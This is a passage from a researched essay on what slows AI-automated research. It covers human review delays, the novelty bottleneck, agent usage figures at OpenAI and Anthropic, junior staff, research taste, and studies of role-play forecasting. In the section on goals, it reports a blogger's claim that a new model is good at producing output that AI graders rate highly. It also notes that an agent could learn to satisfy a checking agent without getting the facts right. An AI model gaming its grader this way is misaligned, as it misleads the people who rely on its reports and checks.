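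Kwa also hopes that agents will show that their work meets the specification, in extreme cases with a formal mathematical proof. Good evidence would save much of the time people now spend checking. But in his own example, the project would end only two days earlier even if the researcher no longer had to read what the models did.

Weak evidence can also do more harm than no evidence, because people stop looking for more. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's tests, so passing may prove little. Someone still has to read every change to find out whether it is acceptable. METR adds that the agents worked without human feedback and might do better with it, but giving feedback also takes time.

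### What people wait for now

Forethought's interviews date from before agents could do much research, so they are mainly useful as a record of what researchers expected. Five researchers each recalled a project that had lasted at least a month, then imagined that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One expected the project to go 50% faster, another 2 to 10 times as fast, a third 8 to 11 times and a fourth 10 times. The fifth gave no figure.

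Amdahl's law converts each of these answers into the share of a project's time spent on things the copies could not speed up. If the copies did all the thinking and coding 30 times as fast, that share would be about 66% for a 1.5-fold speed-up and about 7% for a tenfold speed-up. Some of the variation may be real, because the researchers had different projects in mind. One of them also thought that extra workers might slow each other down, because they would all have to review each other's code.

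By October 2026 there were measurements from Anthropic, where agents did much of the work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude that human attention limits what the company gets out of its agents. In August, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

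*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites the Anthropic report as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If so, an agent that worked instantly would shorten a session by only about 20%, while a person who replied instantly would shorten it by about 80%. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead gives the 80% as a share of session delays, which would not show how long the delays were. It also reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

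An idle agent does not necessarily hold up a project. If an employee leaves five sessions waiting while she does something more valuable, the company loses very little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Anthropic's 80% figure would bear on project duration only if the waiting sessions were on the longest chain of steps in their projects, and it doesn't separate those sessions from the rest.

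Studies of code review measure delays more directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The median change written by AI was 66 lines long, against 41 for other changes. Allowing for size, author and month, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance and drew 9% more reviewer comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision.

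The company kept up by doing less human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes through on an AI's approval. Developers reversed 1.4 times as many changes as before but made 1.8 times as many, so the share they reversed fell by roughly a fifth. That is mildly reassuring, although it doesn't account for mistakes that nobody has noticed.

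AI reviewers have not clearly solved the problem in general software development. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI helped them review faster, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. Perhaps the people with the longest queues were the quickest to adopt it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that most surveyed reviewers were seeing more changes and had to deal with careless AI-written ones from newcomers. Reviewers can often judge a software change within hours, but judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion may take longer.

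### The novelty bottleneck

Jacky Liang argues that some human work would remain however good the agents became. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν (nu) of them are novel, which means that the agent can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. Liang assumes that each kind of effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, so total human effort is

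$$H=(\nu+c_v+c_c+c_d)\,E$$

where the three constants stand for checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents make the bracket smaller, but a task twice as long still takes twice as much human effort. The novel fraction also plays the part of 1 − p in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work is novel, even perfect agents can speed it up at most tenfold.

Liang's simulations illustrate why better agents might help less than one would hope. They measure a person's effort in units, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. With 1,000 decisions, 30% of them novel, the person needs about 840 units if the agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. A much better agent, which also catches most of its own mistakes, reduces this to 360. Specification accounts for 300 of those units, because the person still has to explain what she wants 300 times.

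Liang's model assumes that effort grows in proportion to size, so the simulations can't confirm it. He calls the result "essentially bookkeeping". If an agent learned during a task, so that the novel share fell steadily, specification effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 would then double the effort instead of multiplying it by 100. Liang considers this the most likely way for the argument to fail, but says no current system learns like this.

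The assumption that decisions are independent seems weaker still. A researcher's decision to compare easy-first with hard-first training settles many details of the code. Liang accepts that when high-level decisions settle lower-level ones in this way, specifying a task takes less effort, and that this effort might grow more slowly than the task. That possibility undermines his claim that the effort must either grow in proportion to the task or not grow at all, which he calls the prediction most likely to be wrong.

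His evidence doesn't test the central claim either. He cites METR's 2025 trial, in which developers were slower with AI, but that trial compared work with and without AI and doesn't show how human effort changes with the length of a task. He also notes that agents solved 65–75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 19–21% of those in SWE-EVO, which involve several files. The SWE-EVO tasks may be harder because they are more novel or because they are bigger.

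Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a newer and much larger source, partly supports Liang. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. But Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so human effort depends on the person's expertise as well as on how novel the task is. A proper test of Liang's claim would record how much attention people give to tasks of one, ten and a hundred hours. If he is right, attention should rise about a hundredfold from the shortest tasks to the longest.

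The argument is a good reason to expect people to stay involved in original research, but we can't yet use it to set a limit on speed, because nobody has measured what share of the work is novel. In Kwa's project, the researcher's own thinking, reading and writing hold up the work for only six of the 42 days. When a company takes 14 days to review a report, most of that time is probably spent in a queue, which has little to do with novelty.

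Liang's model of teams is more relevant to project duration. More people can divide the work, but they also have to combine what they and their agents produce. In his example, agents reduce each person's effort tenfold, but the fastest possible completion time falls only from 100 units to 55, because combining ten times as much output takes so long. The result depends on numbers Liang chose for illustration. If agents also did the combining, the same formula would give 32 units, more than three times as fast as the original 100.

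### Would people reorganise around the delays?

Kwa doesn't expect a real project to follow his timeline exactly. He thinks people would run several projects at once, with agents keeping them informed about each. The researcher in his example has about nine days of work in a six-week project, so she could take part in three. She would finish three projects in six weeks, though none would finish sooner. This is the idea behind Gustafson's law, which Liang cites as the counterpart to Amdahl's. People may use faster tools to do more in the same time instead of doing the same amount faster. But her reviewers would also receive three times as many reports, so their queues might grow. Kwa expects researchers to put the extra effort into improving each project once switching between them becomes too disruptive.

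He also expects competition to push some organisations to speed up reviews and experiments. If METR started fine-tuning and requested access before approval, the AI company reviewed the findings in seven days, and METR dropped its last internal review, the project would take 30 days instead of 42. Including the two weeks saved by agents, the project would be 1.9 times as fast as in 2024, and nearly half of the time saved would come from changes that don't require better AI.

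Users of coding agents have already changed how they check the agents' work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from early 2026, in which new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for problems instead of approving every action, so the agent waits less often.

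The incentive to cut human steps grows as agents improve. Removing the company's 14-day review would have made Kwa's project 1.33 times as fast when it took 56 days, and would make it 1.5 times as fast now that it takes 42. Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to argue that competing AI companies will therefore hand over review, and eventually decisions, to agents. This doesn't follow from the law alone, because a company may keep a slow step that prevents expensive mistakes.

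Published AI research code shows some signs that people are reviewing less of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

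## How would research work be organised, and who would choose what to pursue?

Someone who runs many agents has to keep finding work for them. In METR's exercise, agents could implement an idea almost as soon as a player thought of it, so Kwa expected researchers to try their three best ideas at once instead of only the best one. The number of ideas worth trying then depends mostly on how long a person needs to understand the results.

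### One idea or three

Suppose a researcher wants a model to make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. She has three ideas, which she gives a 40%, 30% and 20% chance of working. An idea that works is worth 15 days of her time, and a second success adds nothing. By hand, she needs four days to build each idea and one day to understand the result. If agents build it, she needs only the one day.

If she tries all three, the chance that at least one works is

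$$1-(0.6\times0.7\times0.8)\approx 66\%$$

which is worth about 10 days. The best idea alone is worth 40% of 15, or 6 days.

| | Expected value | Her time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, built by hand | 6 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| Three ideas, built by hand | 10 days | 15 days | −5 days |
| One idea, built by agents | 6 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Three ideas, built by agents | 10 days | 3 days | 7 days |
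| Three ideas, built by agents, each taking twice as long to understand | 10 days | 6 days | 4 days |

She should try only her best idea if she builds it by hand, but all three if agents do the building. A fourth idea with a 10% chance of working would add only half a day of value, which is less than the day she needs to understand it, even though building it would take none of her time. If working on three versions at once doubles the time she needs for each, as in the last row, she would do better to try only one.

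She could also have the agents build all three and read the results in order, stopping at the first success. That takes her two days on average instead of three, though she wouldn't learn whether an idea she didn't read about worked better.

The figures in the table apply only if agents build every idea correctly. If they got half of them wrong, and a faulty version always looked like a failed idea, the net gain from trying three ideas would fall from 7 days to about 3. She would also abandon some good ideas because the agents had built them incorrectly. The figures also leave out the computing time that experiments use, which matters when chips are scarce.

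The evidence is mixed on whether researchers with agents try more ideas. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had risen through 2026 and reached a record in August, although the company's supply of chips had grown too. By November, researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, according to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post about OpenAI's newer charts.

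This is one reader's interpretation of a chart, and the number of experiments doesn't measure the number of ideas. Still, if agents made ideas almost effortless to try and nothing else held researchers back, the number of experiments should have kept rising. Perhaps researchers lacked chips or the time to study results. They may also have used the extra agent work to prepare each experiment better, an improvement the count would not show.

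### Goals instead of instructions

Kwa already writes design documents and has agents implement them. In the exercise, Tom Cunningham imagined going further. He would write down his overall goals, an agent would draft a report based on them, and he would comment on the draft and update the goals before the next draft.

Cunningham saw three difficulties with this. An agent has to be consistent in many arbitrary choices, such as which software library or page layout to use. It must also decide how widely to apply a comment. If he asks for a larger font in one graph, he may want it in that graph only or in every later report. Some of his comments will also be wrong because he has misunderstood the output.

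During 2026, researchers at OpenAI increasingly gave agents longer and higher-level tasks, according to the company's September report. But they could seldom state a goal and leave an agent to complete a long task alone. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

More capable models are not necessarily better at working out what someone wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He also says it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If he is right, Cunningham's plan to have a second agent check every claim in a report has a problem, because the first agent might learn to satisfy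 the checker without getting the facts right. He relies on his own impressions and those of other users, most of whom he says were negative, so this is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

### Jobs for the night

METR's players had to find long, well-defined jobs for agents to do overnight. Real agents could do some of this by 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in March that in one weekend AI finished experiments that used to take him a week of coding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

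In October, OpenAI's agents still completed only an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. A researcher who left three such tasks running overnight would on average find one done in the morning, and would have to work out which one. The agents were better suited to monitoring training runs overnight, because they succeeded at that 79% of the time and it spares a person from getting up to see whether a run has crashed.

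OpenAI's figures on running time don't show how much of this work happened at night. Infobae reports that in October, agents ran each day for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours, which could mean two agents running around the clock or four or five running through a ten-hour working day.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and that it would be wrong to conclude that agents could replace three researchers for every one on the staff. The ratio is based on how long agents run, not how much they achieve, so eight hours spent failing to fix the same bug count as a full workday.

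### Several projects at once

Kwa also expected each researcher to run several projects at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, and over 10% had a peak of at least 16, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

Four agents may all be working on one project. OpenAI's September count included subagents, agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. A researcher who asks for one piece of code might therefore have one agent writing it, a second testing it and two more searching the documentation. She may read only the first agent's report.

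Colleagues differ widely in how much they use agents. In October, the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day at list prices, nearly ten times the median of $2,400. In mid-August, the two figures were a little over $7,000 and $600. Everyone in METR's exercise had the same agents and was learning to use them at the same time. In a real organisation, a few people may already work much as the participants did while most of their colleagues use agents far less, so an average would describe neither group well.

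### How the choice of tasks changes the success rate

OpenAI acknowledges that researchers don't hand over a fixed set of tasks to AI agents, so its success rates are not a good guide to which work people still have to do.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could have a large effect on agents' success rate. Suppose agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 19% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%, the figure OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 51% of the tasks they delegate are easy, the rate rises to 46%, the October figure, without any improvement in the agents.

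Agents almost certainly did improve between March and October, so this is an extreme case. The success rate can also understate progress. If researchers give better agents harder problems, the rate may stay flat while the agents become much more useful. The move to higher-level tasks that OpenAI described in September would have this effect. A company could separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving every new model the same set of old tasks.

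The differences between kinds of work are probably more reliable than the trend, because many are large. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks in building environments, the simulated settings in which companies train and evaluate models. METR does similar work, so its players may have imagined agents that were better at this work than real agents with a similar pattern of strengths would be.

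Anthropic's index estimates what share of all its AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. Every task that Anthropic measured had some human involvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes an example in which Claude finds out why a data pipeline has broken, repairs and tests it, and then asks an engineer whether to put the repair into use.

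The two companies' percentages are not comparable. OpenAI's 46% is a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers chose to delegate, whereas Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, with each task weighted by the human working time it takes. If Claude did its 26% and supervision took no time, people would have 74% of the work left and could get 1.35 times as much done in the same time. Supervision does take time, which lowers this figure, but Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, which raises it.

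Both companies report these numbers about themselves, and both sell the agents. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind Anthropic's index, so the figure will be too high if Claude overrates its own abilities. The sharp rise in six months is more credible than the exact level, provided Anthropic made the ratings the same way throughout.

### Running a laboratory

Cunningham compared his role in the exercise to that of a principal investigator (the senior scientist who heads a university laboratory) or a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. Both spend their days reviewing other people's work, giving advice and waiting for the next version.

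He thinks this is efficient but has a serious weakness. Many heads of laboratories don't have time to follow a detailed statistical argument, so their students have little reason to check it, and the laboratory can end up publishing superficial papers. Cunningham was less worried about agents, because one can always have an agent's work checked with little effort.

That depends on what needs checking. A program can confirm that code runs, but it can't easily confirm that an experiment was worth doing or that its conclusion follows. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop", poor machine-made work that they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. TechRadar lists experiment planning and research judgement among the agents' weak points.

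Errors get through even in mathematics, where checking can be unusually rigorous. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model, many of them with formal proofs that a computer can check. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. These 17 were only about 2% of the 722 papers in the collection (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*), but more corrections followed later in the month. A research manager has a harder job than the readers of those proofs, because a badly designed experiment may contain no error as definite as a wrong sign.

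*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) is the closest test of whether agents can produce good research without a person guiding them. The study gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the two questions.

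Two cases can't establish a failure rate. The authors had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been hard on a different approach. But they knew the subject well enough to notice problems that a busy manager might have missed, and the outcome fits what OpenAI's researchers said about the agents' weak research judgement. Even if agents had done all of a laboratory's engineering, someone would still have had to recognise that neither paper was good enough.

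### What would junior staff do?

Cunningham also felt that in the world of the exercise, "only the senior survive". Junior people would struggle to contribute because they know less about the field. The game's agents could write like an entry-level METR employee, so a manager could ask one for a first draft instead of asking a new colleague.

OpenAI has aimed at the same kind of work. In September it said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later, in an informal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

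In the poll, a small group made a hypothetical choice about help with their own work. Beyond providing that help, an engineer can take responsibility for a system, teach other people and eventually lead a team. The poll also doesn't show whether OpenAI hired fewer junior people. But if researchers prefer an agent to an engineer with years of experience, they would probably also prefer it to a beginner on the same terms.

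Agents are also replacing some of the help that colleagues give each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions.

Asking an agent instead of a colleague could help a newcomer, who can get an answer at any hour without admitting to someone senior that she doesn't understand something. But she may miss what she would have learned from colleagues, such as which results a more experienced researcher finds suspicious. Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know a subject well, which also supports Cunningham's view that agents increase the advantage of experience.

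He may be wrong about who does well in the long run. Expertise in a field takes years to build, but skill at directing agents is new to everyone, and a junior researcher who has it could run experiments that once needed a team. The larger difficulty is producing the next generation of senior researchers. Today's research leaders learned to recognise a bad experiment partly by running many themselves and finding out why they failed. If agents do that work, companies may have to teach judgement deliberately, perhaps by having people predict results and compare their predictions with what happened. None of the evidence from 2026 covers a long enough period to show whether this works.

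### Will research taste stay human?

So far, people have chosen most of what AI companies pursue. OpenAI's researchers said AI was worse than they were at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Pachocki, who trusted AI to run experiments for him, said in March that he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

Researchers' accounts of where their ideas came from are the best evidence of how this is changing. When OpenAI's researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. Those who worked on post-training (the later phases of a model's training) and safety monitoring did the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. But among those who worked on its pretraining, one credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but started to work well only after Codex suggested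 a change.

These are a few people's recollections, and it is often hard to tell who came up with an idea in a long conversation. Researchers may claim too much of the credit, or credit the agent with something they had already half worked out. The change also appeared in only one of three areas. Even so, this is the sort of evidence one would expect to see first if AI were starting to acquire research taste.

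In September, OpenAI also reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This is weaker evidence for a human advantage than it sounds, because planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents made every decision. Choosing between two experiments may take a sentence, while the code for the chosen one takes thousands of lines.

One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers believed he was still better than models at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had "no confidence" that this would last. He has good reasons for both views. Models learn most easily from work that can be checked quickly, and research choices have been slow and expensive to test. But models can already compare two ideas better than experts in some cases, and as agents make experiments cheaper to set up, companies collect many more records of which ideas worked, which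 they could use to improve the models.

The counterargument is that such records contain only the ideas someone chose to try, and mainly show whether a score went up. They are less useful for deciding whether a score measures anything important, or for thinking of new questions. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, people gave the agents their research questions, and the agents still produced work that the authors rejected. AI therefore seems more likely to become good at ranking similar experiments, such as different ways of ordering the same training data, before it becomes good at choosing a research direction.

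Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are promising, matters most when a researcher can't test every idea. In the example of the three ideas, the researcher could try them all, so she didn't need to know which was best. If each idea had needed a large training run and she could have only one, choosing the third instead of the first would have cut her chance of success from 40% to 20%. Easier coding therefore makes taste less important for small experiments, but taste remains very valuable wherever compute limits how many ideas a company can test.

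People might also stay in charge after AI agents had become the better judges. OpenAI said in September that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems, and a company can reserve those decisions for people because it wants people to be accountable for them. Pachocki expects something similar, "a whole research lab in a data center" with people setting its goals. He thinks a handful of people could eventually do work that now takes a very large organisation, and he described the power this would give them as extremely concentrated and in some ways unprecedented.

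## How accurate has role-play been where its forecasts could be checked?

METR's players acted out two days of the future to try to learn about it. Forecasters have long used role-play to predict how people in a dispute will behave, and researchers have checked some of these forecasts against what the real people did. *Role Playing* (J. Scott Armstrong, 2001) reviewed the early evidence, much of it from Armstrong's own experiments. People who acted out a real conflict predicted its outcome more than half the time, while those who only read about it did no better than guessing.

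### Four students and a supermarket

In 1961 the appliance maker Philco wanted to sell its products through a supermarket chain. Families that spent more on groceries would get a larger discount on an appliance, and Philco and the supermarkets would share the cost. Philco needed to know whether the chain would agree.

In Armstrong's version of this case, two students play Philco's managers and two play the supermarket's. They read about their roles and the situation, and prepare for 20 minutes. The two pairs then negotiate at a table representing the supermarket's headquarters until they agree or run out of time. Afterwards each student records a forecast by marking on a form whether the supermarket accepted the plan, accepted a limited version or rejected it. Students who reached no agreement mark what they think would have happened.

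The real supermarket accepted, and 75% of 12 role-play forecasts correctly predicted this. People who read about the case and discussed it without acting it out were right in only 3% of 37 forecasts. Picking an answer at random would have been right 33% of the time.

Armstrong's other cases were a sit-in by Dutch artists who wanted more state support, a pay dispute in American football, a contract negotiation between a journal's editors and its publisher, and a drug company's response to a recommendation to withdraw a dangerous drug. Averaged over the five cases, 56% of role-play forecasts were right, compared with 16% of forecasts made without role-play and about 25% for guessing. Armstrong calls the forecasts made without role-play "expert opinions", but they came largely from the same sort of students as the role-plays, except in the drug case, where he asked mostly economists.

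The football case is the most convincing in one respect, because the students acted it out before anyone knew the real outcome. Six of the ten role-play forecasts predicted a strike. Armstrong published the prediction in a newspaper in July 1982, and the players later went on strike. Meanwhile, an insurance company had been selling policies against a strike on the assumption that one was much less likely. But ten forecasts is a small sample, and six out of ten is consistent with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

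Armstrong, one of the real editors in the journal case, had confidently expected an agreement, but the talks failed. Role-players predicted this 42% of the time and readers 12%, so the role-plays would have warned him that the talks might fail, though they did not show failure as the more likely result. *Predicting the Outcome of Marketing Negotiations* (Armstrong and Hutcherson, 1989) combines this case with Philco's and reports that role-players were right 53% of the time and readers 7%. It counts each pair of players as a separate forecast, although each negotiation involved two pairs, so there were fewer independent results than the totals suggest.

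### Students against game theorists

Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, collected forecasts from specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He emailed 558 addresses, mostly of game theorists, and 21 game theorists sent him forecasts. He used four of Armstrong's cases and added an investment dispute inside British Steel and a nurses' pay dispute. He and Armstrong disguised most of the conflicts so that participants would not recognise them.

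The game theorists made 99 forecasts, of which 37% were right. Another 290 people, mostly students, read the material and used their judgement, and 28% of their 207 forecasts were right. The 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, of which 64% were right. Guessing would have been right 27% of the time. These totals include Armstrong's earlier results, and Green himself ran 39 of the role-plays.

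The game theorists' lead over the other readers came from the drug case, in which 84% of them were right, compared with 76% of the role-players. It was also the only case with no opposing party, because all the roles were members of the company's board. Green suggests that people in this position behave more like the self-interested, calculating actors that game theory often assumes. When Armstrong (2002) left this case out in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, the game theorists scored 28%, the other readers 27% and the role-players 61%, compared with 28% expected from guessing.

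*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) also dropped the drug case and added three conflicts: an employee's complaint about her pay grade, a fight over ownership of a telephone company, and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over river water that had brought them close to war. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were right.

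| Conflict | Guessing | Reading only | Game theorists | Acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| British Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
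| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by luck about once in 256 times. Green and Armstrong also asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each group to be. The median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-players (40%).

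Repeating the role-play and taking the most common answer made the forecasts much more accurate. Green had between 10 and 22 role-play forecasts for each conflict, and the most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with only three for the game theorists. The role-plays missed on the artists' sit-in, where most ended in a smaller concession than the government made.

### What acting adds to thinking

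Armstrong tested whether role-players do better simply because they know more about the people involved. He gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of readers in the Philco and artists cases, and asked them to discuss the situation from each side's point of view and then predict what would happen. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the descriptions.

In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to forecast the decisions made in nine conflicts by imagining themselves in the other side's position, as advisers on negotiation often recommend. Twenty-seven postgraduate students at a naval school, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, made 101 forecasts and were right 31% of the time. Another 103 students with no special expertise made 107 forecasts and were right 33% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups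 of students acted out the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

This is probably because the outcome of a conflict depends on a chain of moves. To predict how nurses and their managers will settle, a reader has to guess the first offer, the nurses' response, the managers' reply, and so on. Someone who guesses each of four moves correctly 70% of the time will get the whole chain right only 24% of the time. Role-players don't have to guess the other side's reply, because another participant provides it.

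Acting in a group also changes what people are willing to do. In the drug case, medical scientists had unanimously concluded that the drug should come off the market. When Armstrong asked people what they would do as individuals, only 2% said they would keep selling it and fight the ban. Other researchers asked 44 people to imagine sitting on the company's board and to vote by post, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. But when people in the same study met and acted as the board, no board withdrew it. Armstrong ran the exercise with 83 groups in 12 countries. None of them recalled the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight, as the real company had done.

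Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment gives a similar result. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and 65% obeyed to the end. Psychology students who only heard about the experiment expected about 1% to do so. Another researcher had 30 people who knew it wasn't real act out the experiment, and 80% obeyed. The role-play overestimated obedience, but it was far closer than the students' estimate.

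### Were the comparisons fair?

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several commentaries alongside Green's 2002 paper, some of which objected to his choice of conflicts. Green reported that Paul Goodwin, as well as Erev, Roth and colleagues, had suggested game theorists might do better with other kinds. He therefore looked at what game theorists had tried to predict in their own research, such as civil unrest and disputes over shared resources, and chose his three new conflicts to match. Game theorists' average accuracy rose from 26% on the earlier conflicts to 39% on the new ones, but role-players scored 63% on the new ones.

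A different kind of selection may have exaggerated the advantage of role-play. Researchers tend to pick conflicts with interesting outcomes, which are often the ones that readers fail to predict. In the three cases that Green took from Armstrong for his 2005 table, readers averaged 11%, well below guessing, so most of them must have found the real outcomes surprising. Role-players averaged 55%, a lead of 44 percentage points. In the five cases that Green prepared himself, readers averaged 43% and role-players 66%, a lead of 23 points. Armstrong answers that role-play removes about half of the readers' errors whether a case is easy or hard. These results fit that claim fairly well, since role-play removed 49% of the errors in Armstrong's cases and 41% in Green's. But the lead in an ordinary dispute should be closer to the smaller one.

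The fixed list of answers is a more serious problem. Except in the football and nurses' disputes, Green's lists were written after the conflict, so whoever wrote them could make sure they included the real outcome, which a forecaster cannot do. The instructions in the 1989 experiments also told role-players to focus their arguments on the listed answers. Readers and game theorists chose from the same lists, so the comparison between methods may still be fair, but 62% probably overstates how accurate role-play would be when nobody knows the possible outcomes in advance.

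Lists of possible answers also make it harder to judge whether a forecast was right. Green asked five people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how useful each answer would have been as a forecast. For three of his eight conflicts, most of them thought that no answer fully matched the real decision. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6 for usefulness, compared with 4.3 for game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for random choices.

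The published accounts of the football case also disagree. Armstrong describes three possible decisions and says that role-plays led to a strike 60% of the time. Green lists four, three of which are strikes of different lengths, and counts only a long strike as right. If Armstrong's 60% covers strikes of any length, the game theorists did better by the same standard, because 88% of them expected a strike of some length. Their average over the eight conflicts would then rise from 31% to 38%, still far below the role-players' average.

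Critics also questioned whether students can stand in for managers or union leaders. Armstrong found little evidence that the choice of role-players matters. In the British Steel case, Green gave senior roles to "natural leaders" and people good at quantitative analysis in eight groups, and five of these groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the other nine. He also had two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators act out the nurses' dispute. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, but the settlement each group thought it would have reached matched the real one. Two groups are too few to show that professionals behave like students, and the professionals' slower bargaining suggests there may be a difference.

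The game theorists in Green's study were unpaid volunteers who spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and few seem to have built a formal model. Five economics students rated how far the volunteers' explanations applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. Green defends the comparison by saying that he wanted to know how well game theorists forecast in practice, and that those with more experience or who spent longer were no more accurate. This is a reasonable answer for a manager deciding whom to hire, but it doesn't show that game theory itself predicts badly. Green accepted in 2005 that nobody had formally tested that.

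For most users, comparing a conflict with similar past ones is a more important alternative to role-play than consulting game theorists. In the thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who made such comparisons in a structured way were right 45% of the time, against 62% for role-play. Their method needs no players, so role-play is worth organising only if its extra accuracy justifies the effort.

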